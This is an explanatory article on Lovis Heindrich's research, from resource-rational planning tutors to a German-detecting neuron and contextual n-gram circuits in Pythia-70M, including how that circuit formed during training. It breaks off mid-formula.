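# Lovis Heindrich's research on n-gram circuits and sparse autoencoders

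## From human planning to the inside of language models

Lovis Heindrich is a German researcher in mechanistic interpretability, the study of what computations a neural network performs. He moved into the field from studying human planning, and two papers make up most of his work in it. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023), Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues traced how a small language model uses one internal unit that responds to German text, and how that use grew during training. In 2025, Heindrich, Philip Torr, Fazl Barez and Veronika Thost tested sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding concepts inside language models, to see whether those concepts still hold on new kinds of data.

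### Darmstadt, Utrecht, Tübingen

Heindrich earned a bachelor's degree in computer science in Darmstadt while also working as a software developer, then a master's in artificial intelligence at Utrecht University, focusing on machine learning, intelligent agents and cognitive processing. These details come from a short biography he wrote as a member of the Rationality Enhancement group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Tübingen. It appears on the ELLIS Institute Tübingen's *Rationality Enhancement* page, which now lists him among the alumni. The biography gives no years, but he must have joined the group by February 2021, when a paper he co-wrote there appeared.

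Falk Lieder, who has a doctorate in neuroscience, ran the group from July 2018 to June 2023, according to his curriculum vitae (Lieder, 2022). Its members built computational models of how people learn and make decisions, and then software meant to help people do both better. Heindrich worked on two of its projects, Strategy Discovery, in which an algorithm searches for good ways to plan, and Cognitive Tutors, in which a computer tutor teaches people what the algorithm found.

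### Putting a price on thinking

A good plan can cost more thought than it is worth. The group therefore scored a planning strategy by what it earns minus what it costs to run, a standard known as resource rationality. Consul, Heindrich and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Human Decision-Making by Discovering Efficient Strategies for Hierarchical Planning*, write the score of a strategy h in an environment e as

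RR(h, e) = E[R | h, e] − λ · E[N | h, e]

Here R is the reward from carrying out the plan, N is the number of planning steps, λ is the penalty per step, and E is the expected value. If one point is subtracted per step, a plan worth 30 points that takes 8 steps to find scores 22. A plan worth 33 points that takes 15 steps to find scores only 18.

The algorithm searches for high-scoring strategies by treating planning as a sequence of decisions. At each step, the planner has some beliefs about the environment and can either think further or stop and act on the best plan so far. Another step of thinking is worthwhile if the expected improvement in the final decision outweighs the time and effort it takes. Computing that improvement exactly is usually infeasible because the number of possible belief states grows exponentially with the size of the problem, so much of the group's technical work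 went into approximations.

The group also had no way to watch people think, so it used a task in which the rewards on a map start out hidden and the participant pays a fee to uncover each one with a click. Each click counts as one planning step.

Heindrich's three planning papers apply this scheme to progressively more realistic problems. Consul and colleagues split planning in two, first choosing a destination and then working out a route to it. With this and a further shortcut, their main method could handle maps of 540 locations in eight hours of computing, whereas its predecessor had managed 36 locations. Heindrich, Consul and Lieder (2023), in *An intelligent tutor for planning in large partially observable environments*, dropped the assumption that one click reveals the true value, so each click returns a noisy estimate and the planner may click again. Their algorithm estimates the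 probability that the next click will change the best route, multiplies it by the expected gain, and subtracts the cost of the click. It is fast because it ignores anything that further clicks might add. It takes about 0.03 seconds per choice, compared with 14 seconds for the strongest rival method they tested, and a tutor that comments on every click needs that speed.

In the 2023 planning paper, Heindrich and colleagues tested such a tutor in an experiment with 330 people recruited online, 37 of whom they excluded under rules fixed in advance. The task was to route an aeroplane across a network of 60 airports, each with an unknown profit or loss. The possible profits and losses were largest at the far end of the network, so it was better to inspect the final destinations first and plan backwards. One group practised with the tutor, which offered a few possible clicks, always including the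 one the algorithm would choose. After a poor choice, it showed the right click and made the learner wait. A second group had a dummy tutor that revealed similar information about the map but gave random advice. A third group practised alone. Everyone did 12 training rounds, on maps that grew from 8 locations to the full 60, and then 10 test rounds without help.

The tutored group's median score was 22.67 points per round after costs. The median was 14.11 with the dummy tutor and 11.46 with no tutor, and the difference between these two control groups was not statistically significant. The algorithm scored 22.41 on the same maps as the tutored group.

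Tutored participants matched the algorithm's score, but the median participant chose the same click as the algorithm only 32% of the time. They did learn the overall order of planning, and 71% of them worked backwards from the destinations, compared with 16% of those who had practised alone. They were much worse at judging when a second look at the same airport was worth the fee. The result is solid for this task, but it is weak evidence about planning elsewhere because the last training rounds used the same 60-airport network as the test.

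Heindrich and Lieder (2024), in *Leveraging automatic strategy discovery to teach people how to select better projects*, used a task closer to practice. They modelled it on an Iranian financial institution's choice among five projects, with six advisers rating each project on six criteria. The algorithm's strategy was to ask the most reliable adviser about the most heavily weighted criterion, and to seek a second opinion only after a top mark. In an experiment with 301 people, the tutored group scored 0.33 standard deviations above a policy of asking questions at random, while people without a tutor did no better than random. The algorithm scored 1.17 on the same scale. Tutored participants sought the second opinion correctly in only 11% of test rounds.

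### The summer of 2023

Heindrich entered interpretability through MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, formerly SERI MATS), a programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors. Rocket, Gil and colleagues report in *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* that 461 people applied for that summer's round and 60 reached the main research phase, under 15 mentors. That phase followed a month of remote training in June and ran from 10 July to 1 September, mostly in Berkeley. About a fifth of the final projects were in mechanistic interpretability.

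His mentor was Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, and the project became the paper on the German-detecting unit. Heindrich and Lucia Quirke led it as equal contributors, ran all the experiments and wrote the text. Nanda was the main supervisor. The second supervisor was Wes Gurnee of MIT, whose earlier work had identified similar language-specific units.

MATS then offered an extension in London and Berkeley from 18 September to 1 January, and accepted 25 of the 33 scholars who applied. In a later funding application, Heindrich wrote that he had trained and evaluated sparse autoencoders during this period. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rebuild a language model's internal activity from a large set of features, using only a few at a time. Interest in the method was growing quickly. Nanda published an open-source replication of work on it by the AI company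 Anthropic on 23 October 2023, according to LessWrong's *Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)* index. Heindrich received the grant he had applied for in 2024, and it funded a research visit to Oxford that led to the 2025 paper.

### What goes on in one German sentence

The Tübingen researchers had to make people click because they could not observe thought directly. A researcher can read every number a language model computes, but it is hard to know what the numbers mean. A short German sentence can introduce the basic vocabulary for that problem: *Das Parlament stimmt heute ab*, "Parliament votes today". The verb is *abstimmen*, "to vote", and in this sentence German grammar requires its first syllable, *ab*, to go at the end.

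A language model works on **tokens**, which can be whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A model with a mostly English vocabulary might split the sentence into *Das*, *Parlament*, *stim*, *mt*, *heute* and *ab*. At each token, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After *heute*, it has to spread probability across more than one token, because *ab* and *über* ("on", as in a vote on something) are both good continuations.

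The **loss** measures how well those bets turned out. For a single token it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually followed:

loss = −ln p(next token)

If the model gives *ab* a probability of 0.5, the loss there is about 0.69, and if it gives 0.05, the loss is about 3.0. Training adjusts the model's weights to lower the average loss over an enormous amount of text. Researchers also use loss to find out what parts of a model do. If they disable one part and the loss on German text rises, that part was helping the model predict German.

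Between input and output, a transformer (the standard design for language models) keeps one running vector, a long list of numbers, at each token position. This is the **residual stream**. Every layer reads from it and adds something back. If x is the vector at one position before a layer, then after the layer it is

x_new = x + a + m

The term a comes from the layer's attention part, which brings in information from earlier positions, so the vector at *heute* can carry a trace of *stimmt*. The term m comes from the feed-forward part, also called the MLP (multilayer perceptron), which works on each position separately. Because layers add to the stream and do not overwrite it, what an early layer writes can remain readable many layers later.

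The feed-forward part consists of **MLP neurons**. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a fixed non-linear function to get a single number, its activation. It then adds a fixed output vector, scaled by that activation, to the stream. This happens at every token, so each neuron has six activations in the example sentence. A neuron that detects German would be strongly active at most of those six tokens, and weakly active or inactive throughout "Parliament votes today".

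Unlike these neurons, the typical neuron in a transformer responds to several unrelated things, as Quirke and colleagues note. The usual explanation is **superposition**, in which the model stores more features than it has neurons or dimensions, so the features have to overlap. For example, two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but three features can share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. A feature at full strength then also registers as −0.5 along each of the other two. This interference does little harm as long as few features are active at once, which is plausible for language because most words and topics are absent from any given sentence.

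Sparse autoencoders are meant to undo the overlap, and as they spread, researchers came to regard the single neuron as a poor unit of study, though that view has since weakened. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoder features do, and they built a method for tracing computations directly on neurons. Their findings make a 2023 study of one neuron look less dated.

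A **circuit** is a set of connected components that carry out an identifiable computation. Suppose an early neuron detects German and writes that information into the residual stream at *heute*. A later neuron reads it, along with information about *stimmt* that attention has carried forward, and raises the probability of *ab*. The two neurons, the weights that link them, and the attention that carried *stimmt* forward would form a small circuit. To show that this circuit exists, a researcher has to interfere with the first neuron and see whether the second changes, since observing that both are active at once isn't enough.

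A **linear probe** is a simple classifier that predicts a label, such as "German" or "English", from a weighted sum of a model's activations. Researchers train it on examples with known labels and test it on others. The input can be the whole residual stream or a single neuron. With a single neuron, the probe amounts to labelling text as German when the activation is above a threshold. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. For example, a neuron can identify German almost perfectly while contributing almost nothing to the prediction of *ab*.

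All of this describes a model at one point in its training. A **checkpoint** is a copy of a model saved during training, and the developers of Pythia, the family of models that Quirke and colleagues studied, released many for each model. A researcher can run the same German sentence through successive checkpoints, note when the loss on *ab* falls, and compare that with when probing first reveals a neuron that detects German.

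## A German-detecting neuron and the word sequences that depend on it

Quirke and Heindrich studied German in Pythia-70M, a model small enough for one neuron to matter, with about 12,000 MLP neurons in six layers. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues had already searched it and six larger Pythia models for neurons that track recognisable properties of text. They trained linear probes on a few neurons at a time, sometimes only one, and covered more than 100 properties, including the language of European Parliament speeches. For language, they averaged each neuron's activation over a passage and trained the probe to distinguish one language from all the others. They found that some neurons could each identify a language on their own, and called these context neurons.

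Gurnee and colleagues had expected language to be a good candidate for a dedicated neuron. "This text is French" is true at nearly every token of a French passage and affects nearly every prediction, so interference with that feature would harm many predictions. Word sequences are better suited to superposition, because there are vast numbers of them, each is rare, and only one sequence of a given length can end at any one token. For the phrase "social security", they found three neurons in the same layer that each also responded to many unrelated phrases. The sum of the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else they observed.

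Fixing a French neuron at zero in the 70-million-parameter model raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. Doing the same in the largest model, which has 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons, raised it by only 0.2%. Small models are therefore convenient for studying language neurons, but large models may not rely so heavily on a single neuron.

### Finding the neuron

Quirke and colleagues narrowed the question to German against English, using 2,000 European Parliament passages in each language. For every neuron in the model, they collected 10,000 activations on German text and 10,000 on English. They fitted a probe to 16,000 of these, chosen at random, and tested it on the other 4,000. The probe takes a single activation a and estimates

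p(German) = 1 / (1 + e^−(wa + b))

where w and b are fitted numbers.

They scored each probe by F1, which combines precision (the share of "German" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of German cases found):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The best neuron was L3N669, neuron 669 in layer 3, which is the fourth of six layers because numbering starts at 0. Its F1 had reached 0.97 by checkpoint 30, still early in training. With 2,000 German activations in the test set, for example, a probe would score 0.97 if it missed 60 of them and mislabelled 60 English ones as German. A probe that labelled everything German would score 0.67.

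Distinguishing German from English is an easy test, though, and a neuron that responded to both Dutch and German could do just as well on it. Gurnee and colleagues' probes were stricter in this respect because they compared each language with all the others.

### Taking the signal away

To find out whether the model uses the neuron, Quirke and colleagues used **mean ablation**, holding L3N669 at its average activation on English text while the model read German. If a is the neuron's normal activation, ā the English average and w_out its output vector, the intervention changes what the neuron adds to the residual stream from a·w_out to ā·w_out. Later layers may rely on some constant contribution from the neuron, which mean ablation preserves but setting the neuron to zero would remove. Arora and colleagues note that zeroing can also put a model into states it would never reach by itself.

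In the fully trained model, the ablation raised the loss on German text by over 10%, a large effect for one neuron in 12,000. A rise from 3.0 to 3.3 per token, for example, would mean that the model typically gave the correct next token about a quarter less probability. Ablating most of the other neurons that passed the German probe at some point in training made no noticeable difference.

The figure reflects both the loss of a useful signal and the effect of giving later layers a misleading one, because the intervention sets the neuron to its average value on English text.

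### Two routes to the output

L3N669 can affect a prediction in two ways, which Quirke and colleagues call the **direct effect** and the **indirect effect**. In the direct effect, the neuron's contribution to the residual stream changes the logits, the scores the model computes from the stream for every token in its vocabulary. In the indirect effect, that contribution changes the outputs of components in layers 4 and 5, which then change the logits. Quirke and colleagues separated the two effects by patching, or copying activations from one run of the model into another.

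For the direct effect, they ran the model normally and saved the activations of all later layers. They then ran it again with the neuron ablated and put the saved activations back in. Since the later layers behaved as if nothing had happened, any rise in loss came through the direct route. For the indirect effect, they did the reverse: they saved the later activations from an ablated run and put them into a run with the neuron intact. If z(a) stands for the activations of the later layers when the neuron's value is a, and L is the loss, then

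direct effect = L(ā, z(a)) − L(a, z(a))

indirect effect = L(a, z(ā)) − L(a, z(a))

On German text in general, both effects were large.

The direct effect has a simple explanation. **Direct logit attribution** takes the dot product of the neuron's output vector with the column of the unembedding matrix (the weights that turn the final stream into logits) for a given token t:

DLA(t) = w_out · W_U[t]

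The result is how much one unit of activation raises or lowers that token's logit. In an invented two-dimensional model where w_out is (2, −1), the result is 3 for a token with the column (1, −1) and 0 for a token with the column (1, 2). The calculation uses only weights, so it requires no input text.

Quirke and colleagues applied it to the 200 most frequent tokens in each language, minus numbers, punctuation and tokens common to both, which left 188 per language. L3N669 strongly boosted the common German tokens and had almost no effect on the English ones. The neuron therefore works partly by making frequent German words more likely whenever the text is German, regardless of what the sentence says.

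### Choosing 189 trigrams

To study the indirect effect, which acts through later layers, Quirke and colleagues looked for German trigrams that depend on L3N669. A trigram is a sequence of three tokens, and the model has to predict the third from the first two. They kept trigrams that the normal model predicted well, that it predicted much worse when the neuron was ablated, and for which the indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

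They then checked that the three tokens were enough on their own. They built random prompts out of 20 tokens drawn from the 100 most frequent in German, and put the trigram at the end. These prompts are still recognisably German but have no meaning to help with the prediction. In the trained model, ablating L3N669 more than doubled the loss on the final set of 189 trigrams.

As an example of these effects, suppose the model splits *Grundlage* ("basis") into the trigram *Gr*, *und* and *lage*. All the numbers here are invented. After *Gr* and *und*, the logit of *lage* is 1.0 higher than that of everything else combined, so its probability is 1 / (1 + e^−1.0), or 0.731. The German neuron directly contributes 0.1 of that lead, and later layers that use the neuron's output contribute 0.8.

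| What is removed | Lead of *lage* | Probability | Loss | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 | – |
| Direct route | 0.9 | 0.711 | 0.341 | 0.028 |
| Indirect route | 0.2 | 0.550 | 0.598 | 0.285 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.525 | 0.644 | 0.331 |

This trigram would pass the filters. The two separate effects add up to 0.313, less than the total of 0.331, because loss is not a linear function of the logits.

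Quirke and colleagues kept only trigrams with a large indirect effect, so the presence of that effect in all 189 is a result of the selection. The trigrams therefore can't be used to estimate what share of German trigrams depend on the neuron. The researchers acknowledge this cherry-picking. The general loss figures are better evidence that the indirect route matters, because they come from ordinary German text.

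The dependence is also weaker than some of the paper's wording suggests. In the abstract of a workshop version, Quirke and colleagues write that the neuron serves to "unlock" these sequences. But doubling the loss on a token squares its probability, so a prediction of *lage* at 0.73 falls to 0.53, which is a large drop but still leaves *lage* as the most likely next token.

### Why make a word depend on the language?

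*lage* is already predictable from *Gr* and *und*, so it is not obvious why the model should also need to detect German. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the extra condition reduces interference. The model probably stores word sequences in superposition, so unrelated text can partly activate the detector for *Grundlage*. A detector that also needs the German signal would stay inactive on English text.

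A simplified detector shows how this could work. Let its activation be

max(0, g + u + d − 2.5)

where g and u are 1 if the last two tokens are *Gr* and *und*, and d is 1 if the German neuron is active. In a German sentence the activation is 0.5. In an English sentence about Mrs Grundy, the same two tokens might occur, but the sum is 2 − 2.5, so the detector does nothing. Without the German input, the threshold would have to be lower, say 1.5, and "Mrs Grundy" would set it off. So would any other English phrase whose overlapping features happened to add up to more than 1.5.

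The idea is plausible and fits what Gurnee and colleagues found about "social security", but Quirke and colleagues offered it as speculation and did not test it. If it is right, the benefit should appear on text in other languages, because in the simplified detector d is 1 for all German text and so the German condition does not help rule out other German phrases. A researcher could test this by holding L3N669 at its German level while the model processes English text, then checking whether the later layers raise the probability of German endings and the loss increases.

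### Who detects the trigrams?

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Quirke and colleagues attribute the trigrams to "late layer neurons" that recognise and continue them. Later they say that the contextual n-grams are not aligned with the neuron basis, meaning no single neuron corresponds to a given sequence. Both statements can be true if groups of late neurons detect each trigram together and each neuron belongs to many groups, as with the three neurons for "social security".

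The experiments do not show whether each trigram has its own neuron or shares neurons with others in superposition. The patching replaced everything in the later layers at once, including attention, so it established that the German signal from L3N669 passes through those layers but did not identify the neurons that use it. The number of trigrams does not answer the question either, because layers 4 and 5 have about 4,000 neurons between them and each of the 189 trigrams could easily have had its own. Superposition becomes hard to avoid only when one counts all the other sequences the model has learned, in every language and in code.

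Later work on other models suggests what the missing parts could look like. On the input side, Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, studied the first layer of GPT-2 Small, where some attention heads spread their attention broadly over the preceding text and pay little regard to its content. Gibson approximated the combined input from six of these heads to neuron j as a weighted sum over the tokens x_i:

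input_j ≈ Σ pos_i × contribution_j(x_i)

Here pos_i is a weight that depends on position, and each token makes a fixed contribution. For one neuron, *favour*, *Labour* and *London* push the sum one way and *color*, *center* and *Texas* push it the other, so its activation tracks whether the text is in Commonwealth or American English. A German neuron could get its signal from a similar sum over German-looking tokens, although Gibson's approximation covers only the first layer and L3N669 is three layers deeper.

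In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) used ten million prompts to search Llama-3.1-8B for groups of neurons that repeatedly act together. One group of six neurons in five layers acts much like a contextual n-gram, raising the probability of *each* when the phrase "each other" is coming but not affecting it in other contexts.

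Shilov and colleagues also ran a test that the 2023 paper lacks. Besides removing a group of neurons to see whether the prediction breaks, they kept the group and removed the other MLP neurons in the same layers, except for a few "always on" neurons, which rank among the most important on more than a fifth of all prompts. Their best-documented group makes words that begin with a vowel more likely after *an*. Its six neurons are spread over six layers, which contain 86,016 MLP neurons in total. Removing the six changed the output drastically. The median Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is 0 when they are identical, was 4.99. Keeping only those six and four "always on" neurons in these layers gave a median of 0.053. Removing any one of the six did almost no damage, because the others compensated. An experiment that ablates a single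 neuron, like the one on L3N669, would have missed this group.

These groups are far from a full account of the model. Limited to 128 neurons each, they explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, and of at least twelve layers on 3.3%. Neurons can explain some narrow tasks more fully. Using a similar pair of tests, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 MLP neurons to account almost completely for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects.

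### Are neurons enough?

By late 2026, results like these had led researchers to argue about whether language models can be understood neuron by neuron. Cammarata made the most optimistic case that October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. From preliminary audits of one model, he estimated that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. He thinks a neuron that seems to have a jumble of unrelated meanings has usually branched out from an older meaning during training. In one of his examples, a neuron first responded to the letters "iy", later to the abbreviation "diy", and eventually to the phrase written out in full, "do it yourself".

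The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of a Qwen model raised its loss by only 2.9%. That result covers one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, while the number needed rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. A circuit with that many neurons may be too big for anyone to follow, even if it uses a small share of the model's neurons.

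Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied the outputs of neurons as well as the inputs that activate them. One neuron in a Llama model promotes the token *John* in two unrelated prompts, one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels and one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. A late neuron in Pythia could likewise promote a token that ends many different German sequences, and it would look incoherent to anyone who studied only its inputs.

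Stefan Heimersheim, an interpretability researcher formerly at Apollo Research and FAR.AI, accepts that many neurons have clearer meanings than the field had thought, but he doubts that neurons will suffice. One of his two main reasons is that language models seem to perform more separate computations than they have neurons, which would be impossible if each neuron had only one meaning. Posting as stefanhex, he gives the example of a model that completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" by detecting *Michael*, *Jordan* and *sport* together. He thinks MLP layers detect more of these combinations than they have neurons. A contextual trigram has the same form, with *Gr*, *und* and German as the three conditions, so his argument supports the reading in which the trigrams have no neurons of their own.

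He also worries that the examples on which a neuron fires most strongly can suggest a plausible but incomplete explanation. When Gurnee and colleagues ran a layer 1 neuron in Pythia-70M over 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were German words beginning with *Schönhe*, as in *Schönheit* ("beauty"), but the neuron also responds to "prime factors" and many other unrelated phrases. The evidence that L3N669 detects German is stronger, since it includes thousands of activations in each language and the damage done by ablation. But those activations all came from parliamentary speeches, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that random samples are unlikely to reveal whether a neuron also responds to something very rare.

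## How the circuit formed during training

To see which parts of the model formed first, Quirke and colleagues repeated their measurements on checkpoints from throughout Pythia-70M's training. They found that the model had learned both the trigrams and the German neuron long before the trigrams depended on the neuron.

The checkpoints are unevenly spaced, so their numbers are not proportional to the amount of training done. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023), in *Pythia*, describe 154 checkpoints per model: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step is one update of the weights, on about 2.1 million tokens. Quirke and colleagues number the checkpoints without giving the steps, and they could be counting from 0 or from 1. Either way, checkpoint 10 falls in the first 0.4% of training, and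 checkpoints 20 to 100 span 80,000 steps, more than half of training.

### Learned early, connected late

Around checkpoint 10, the loss on almost all of the 189 trigrams dropped steeply, then improved only slightly afterwards. L3N669 formed during the same rapid change, or phase transition, and its F1 reached 0.9 by checkpoint 13. The loss on ordinary English and German text fell at the same time, so the model was also learning much else.

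Ablating the German neuron at checkpoint 20 raised the loss on German text by only 0.4%, but by checkpoint 100 the increase was over 10%. On the chosen trigrams, ablation had a negligible effect before checkpoint 30. The effect then grew until the increase in loss exceeded the loss without ablation. If *Grundlage* is typical of these trigrams, the early model could complete *Gr* and *und* with *lage* whether or not the neuron was active, but the later model did much worse without it.

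Quirke and colleagues call the result a **second-order circuit**, meaning one built from circuits that had already formed separately. The abstract of the earlier workshop version called it a "hierarchical feature" and said that the neuron's own circuit also formed gradually. The final paper reports that the neuron mostly formed during the phase transition and that only the connection to the trigrams formed gradually.

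The connection brought no visible fall in loss, even though the model came to depend on it heavily. Invented numbers show how both can be true. Suppose 95% of the places where *und* follows *Gr* are in German text, and *lage* comes next in 60% of those and never in the other 5%. A model that ignores the language should give *lage* a probability of 0.57, and a model that uses it should give 0.60 in German text. Knowing the language therefore lowers the loss on *lage* in German text by ln(0.60 / 0.57), or about 0.05. Ablation measures how badly the model does when it loses a signal that its later layers have come to require. That damage can be large even if the signal never improved the prediction much.

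### The German neurons that disappeared

At first, L3N669 was one of many high-scoring neurons. Quirke and colleagues found 229 neurons, nearly 2% of the model's total, that scored an F1 of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them peaked around checkpoint 10, and their scores fell sharply by checkpoint 15. Ablating them one at a time usually had no noticeable effect on the loss in either language.

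Quirke and colleagues do not know why the model formed so many German detectors that it barely used. They point to a similar pattern in image classifiers, where neurons that respond to a single class of image form early and later fade. The importance of those neurons rises and falls with their selectivity, whereas most of the German neurons were never important.

One simple explanation, which nobody has tested, is that the model never used these neurons to detect language. If language is among the first properties that the residual stream represents, many partly trained neurons will vary with it, and a probe will score them highly even though no later layer uses their output. The correlation would then fade as training gives the neurons other functions.

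The extra neurons also make the timeline harder to interpret. Removing one of many redundant neurons may do nothing because the others supply the same signal, as Shilov and colleagues found with the group that handles words after *an*. The trigrams could therefore have depended on the German signal all along, even if that dependence only later became concentrated in L3N669. In the simplest version of this idea, the other detectors supplied the signal early on. But most of them had gone by checkpoint 15, and ablating L3N669 still had only a tiny effect at checkpoint 20, which counts against that version. The signal could still have been spread over many neurons too weak to reach an F1 of 0.85. A researcher could check by removing the difference between German and English from the whole residual stream at an early checkpoint and measuring whether the model predicts the trigrams less well.

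F1 also does not measure the size of a signal. A neuron whose activation is 0.02 on German and 0.01 on English can separate the two languages perfectly while adding almost nothing to the residual stream. If L3N669's activations or output weights grew after checkpoint 13, ablating it would do more damage even if the later layers had not changed. Measuring the neuron's output at each checkpoint, along with the later layers' response to a fixed amount of it, would distinguish a stronger signal from a new connection.

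### An argument against learning in steps

The slow growth of the circuit matters beyond German because it appears to contradict a general theory of how networks learn. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that networks acquire abilities in discrete pieces, which they call quanta. *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) summarises the proposal as three hypotheses:

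- A network learns a number of separate computations, each of which reduces the loss.
- It learns the most useful ones first.
- How often it uses a quantum falls off as a power law along that order, which would explain why loss declines so regularly as models grow.

The theory allows for smooth curves. Michaud and colleagues call a prediction monogenic if it depends on a single quantum, and polygenic if it depends on several. A monogenic prediction improves in one jump, while the small jumps of a polygenic one can add up to look like steady progress. They found that most tokens in natural text improve at several model sizes, which suggests that most are polygenic. They also concede that these labels assume the theory is correct, and that what networks learn may not be discrete.

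Quirke and colleagues present the contextual n-gram circuit as a complication for the theory, because it formed over tens of thousands of steps without a visible drop in the loss. They suggest that circuits that rearrange existing mechanisms may form differently from circuits that lower the loss, but they do not claim that this falsifies the theory.

The lack of a fall in loss weakens the circuit as a counterexample to Michaud and colleagues' theory of quanta. Quanta reduce loss by definition, so the theory doesn't cover a circuit that doesn't reduce it. If the circuit did help a little, either on these trigrams or by preventing mistakes in other languages, it could count as a collection of small quanta under the theory. The case against the theory therefore rests on the circuit's gradual growth, and the evidence for that growth has two weaknesses.

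Quirke and colleagues plotted summary figures for the 189 trigrams together. These could rise gradually even if each trigram came to depend on the neuron in a single jump, as long as the jumps happened at different times. In an invented example with five trigrams, the extra loss under ablation jumps from 0 to 0.5 for the first trigram at checkpoint 30, to 0.2 for the second at checkpoint 45, to 0.4 for the third at checkpoint 60, to 0.3 for the fourth at checkpoint 75, and to 0.6 for the fifth at checkpoint 90.

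| Checkpoint | Trigrams that have jumped | Mean extra loss | Median extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 45 | 2 | 0.14 | 0 |
| 60 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| 75 | 4 | 0.28 | 0.3 |
| 90 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.4 |

No trigram changes gradually, but the mean across trigrams rises from the start. The median stays at zero until more than half of the trigrams have jumped, and then it rises too.

The other weakness is how Quirke and colleagues selected the trigrams. They acknowledge that they picked ones that depend heavily on the neuron, and so make no claim about trigrams in general. But this choice could also distort the trend over time. If every trigram's dependence had drifted up and down at random during training, with no overall trend, the ones that ended highest would still, on average, show a rise.

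The result on all German text avoids the selection problem, because nobody picked that text for its dependence on the neuron. The rise from 0.4% to over 10% is also too large to be chance. But this result averages over many more kinds of prediction than the trigram result does, so it could hide even more separate jumps. It also includes the neuron's direct boost to common German tokens, which is unrelated to trigrams.

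It is therefore well established that the model came to rely on L3N669 over a long period, but not that any single prediction did so smoothly. Quirke and colleagues published their code and data, so the obvious next step is to plot the 189 trigrams one by one. If each curve had a single jump, at scattered times, that would support Michaud and colleagues' theory. Smooth individual curves would be harder for the theory to explain. Michaud and colleagues could still split each curve into smaller quanta, but then it is hard to see what observation could count against the theory.

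### Was the sudden change an effect of the training schedule?

The contrast between sudden and gradual learning also depends on how sudden the early change was. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the learning-rate warm-up partly caused this change. The learning rate sets how far each step moves the weights, and in Pythia it rose linearly from zero over the first 1,430 steps, or 1% of training. The phase transition began while the rate was still well below its peak.

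A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the rate climbs to a peak η over W steps, the total of all the learning rates up to step s is about

total = η · s² / (2W)

Doubling s quadruples the total, and each early checkpoint is twice as far into training as the one before, so the weights have had roughly four times as much opportunity to move by each new checkpoint. Between steps 256 and 512, for example, the total rises from about 23 to 92 times the peak rate. A process that advanced steadily with this total would look sudden when plotted against checkpoint number. This weakens the claim that the trigrams and the neuron appeared suddenly, but not the finding that they appeared before the dependence between them.

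The released checkpoints are also too far apart to show some early changes. *Pythia-160M Retrained (seed 42), dense checkpoints* is a larger Pythia model that was retrained and saved every 50 steps through part of early training, to study a temporary dip in its ability to work out which of two people a sentence refers to. The low point came at step 2,850, between two of the original checkpoints. Retraining Pythia-70M with a longer warm-up, and saving it as often, would show whether the phase transition moves with the schedule.

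Quirke and colleagues add that they studied only one small model, and that L3N669 may contribute to circuits they did not find. They also had only one training run of Pythia-70M. EleutherAI's Pythia family has since gained nine more runs at each size up to 410 million parameters, with different random starting points. Researchers could now check whether a German neuron goes through the same stages in each run.

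### Later work on how models learn n-grams

Research since 2023 has shown more about the order in which models learn word sequences than about how the circuits for them join up. In the broadest study, *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) examined more than 1,400 checkpoints, including those of Pythia. They counted how often sequences of one to five words occur in the training data and compared the resulting probabilities with those the models gave to English words. The models' predictions first resembled word frequencies, then two-word statistics, then longer ones, moving away from the shorter statistics at each stage. The same order appeared in two non-transformer architectures, so it is unlikely to be specific to Pythia.

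This fits the early part of the German timeline, when the neuron forms partly by making common German tokens more likely. It has little bearing on second-order circuits, because Michaelov and colleagues measured only what the models predicted. A circuit that changes how a model reaches a prediction but hardly changes the prediction itself would not show up in their correlations.

Even the trigram statistics themselves need careful handling. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) splits the log-probability of a third token into three parts:

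log p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) = log p(x₃) + PMI(x₃; x₂) + PMI(x₃; x₁ | x₂)

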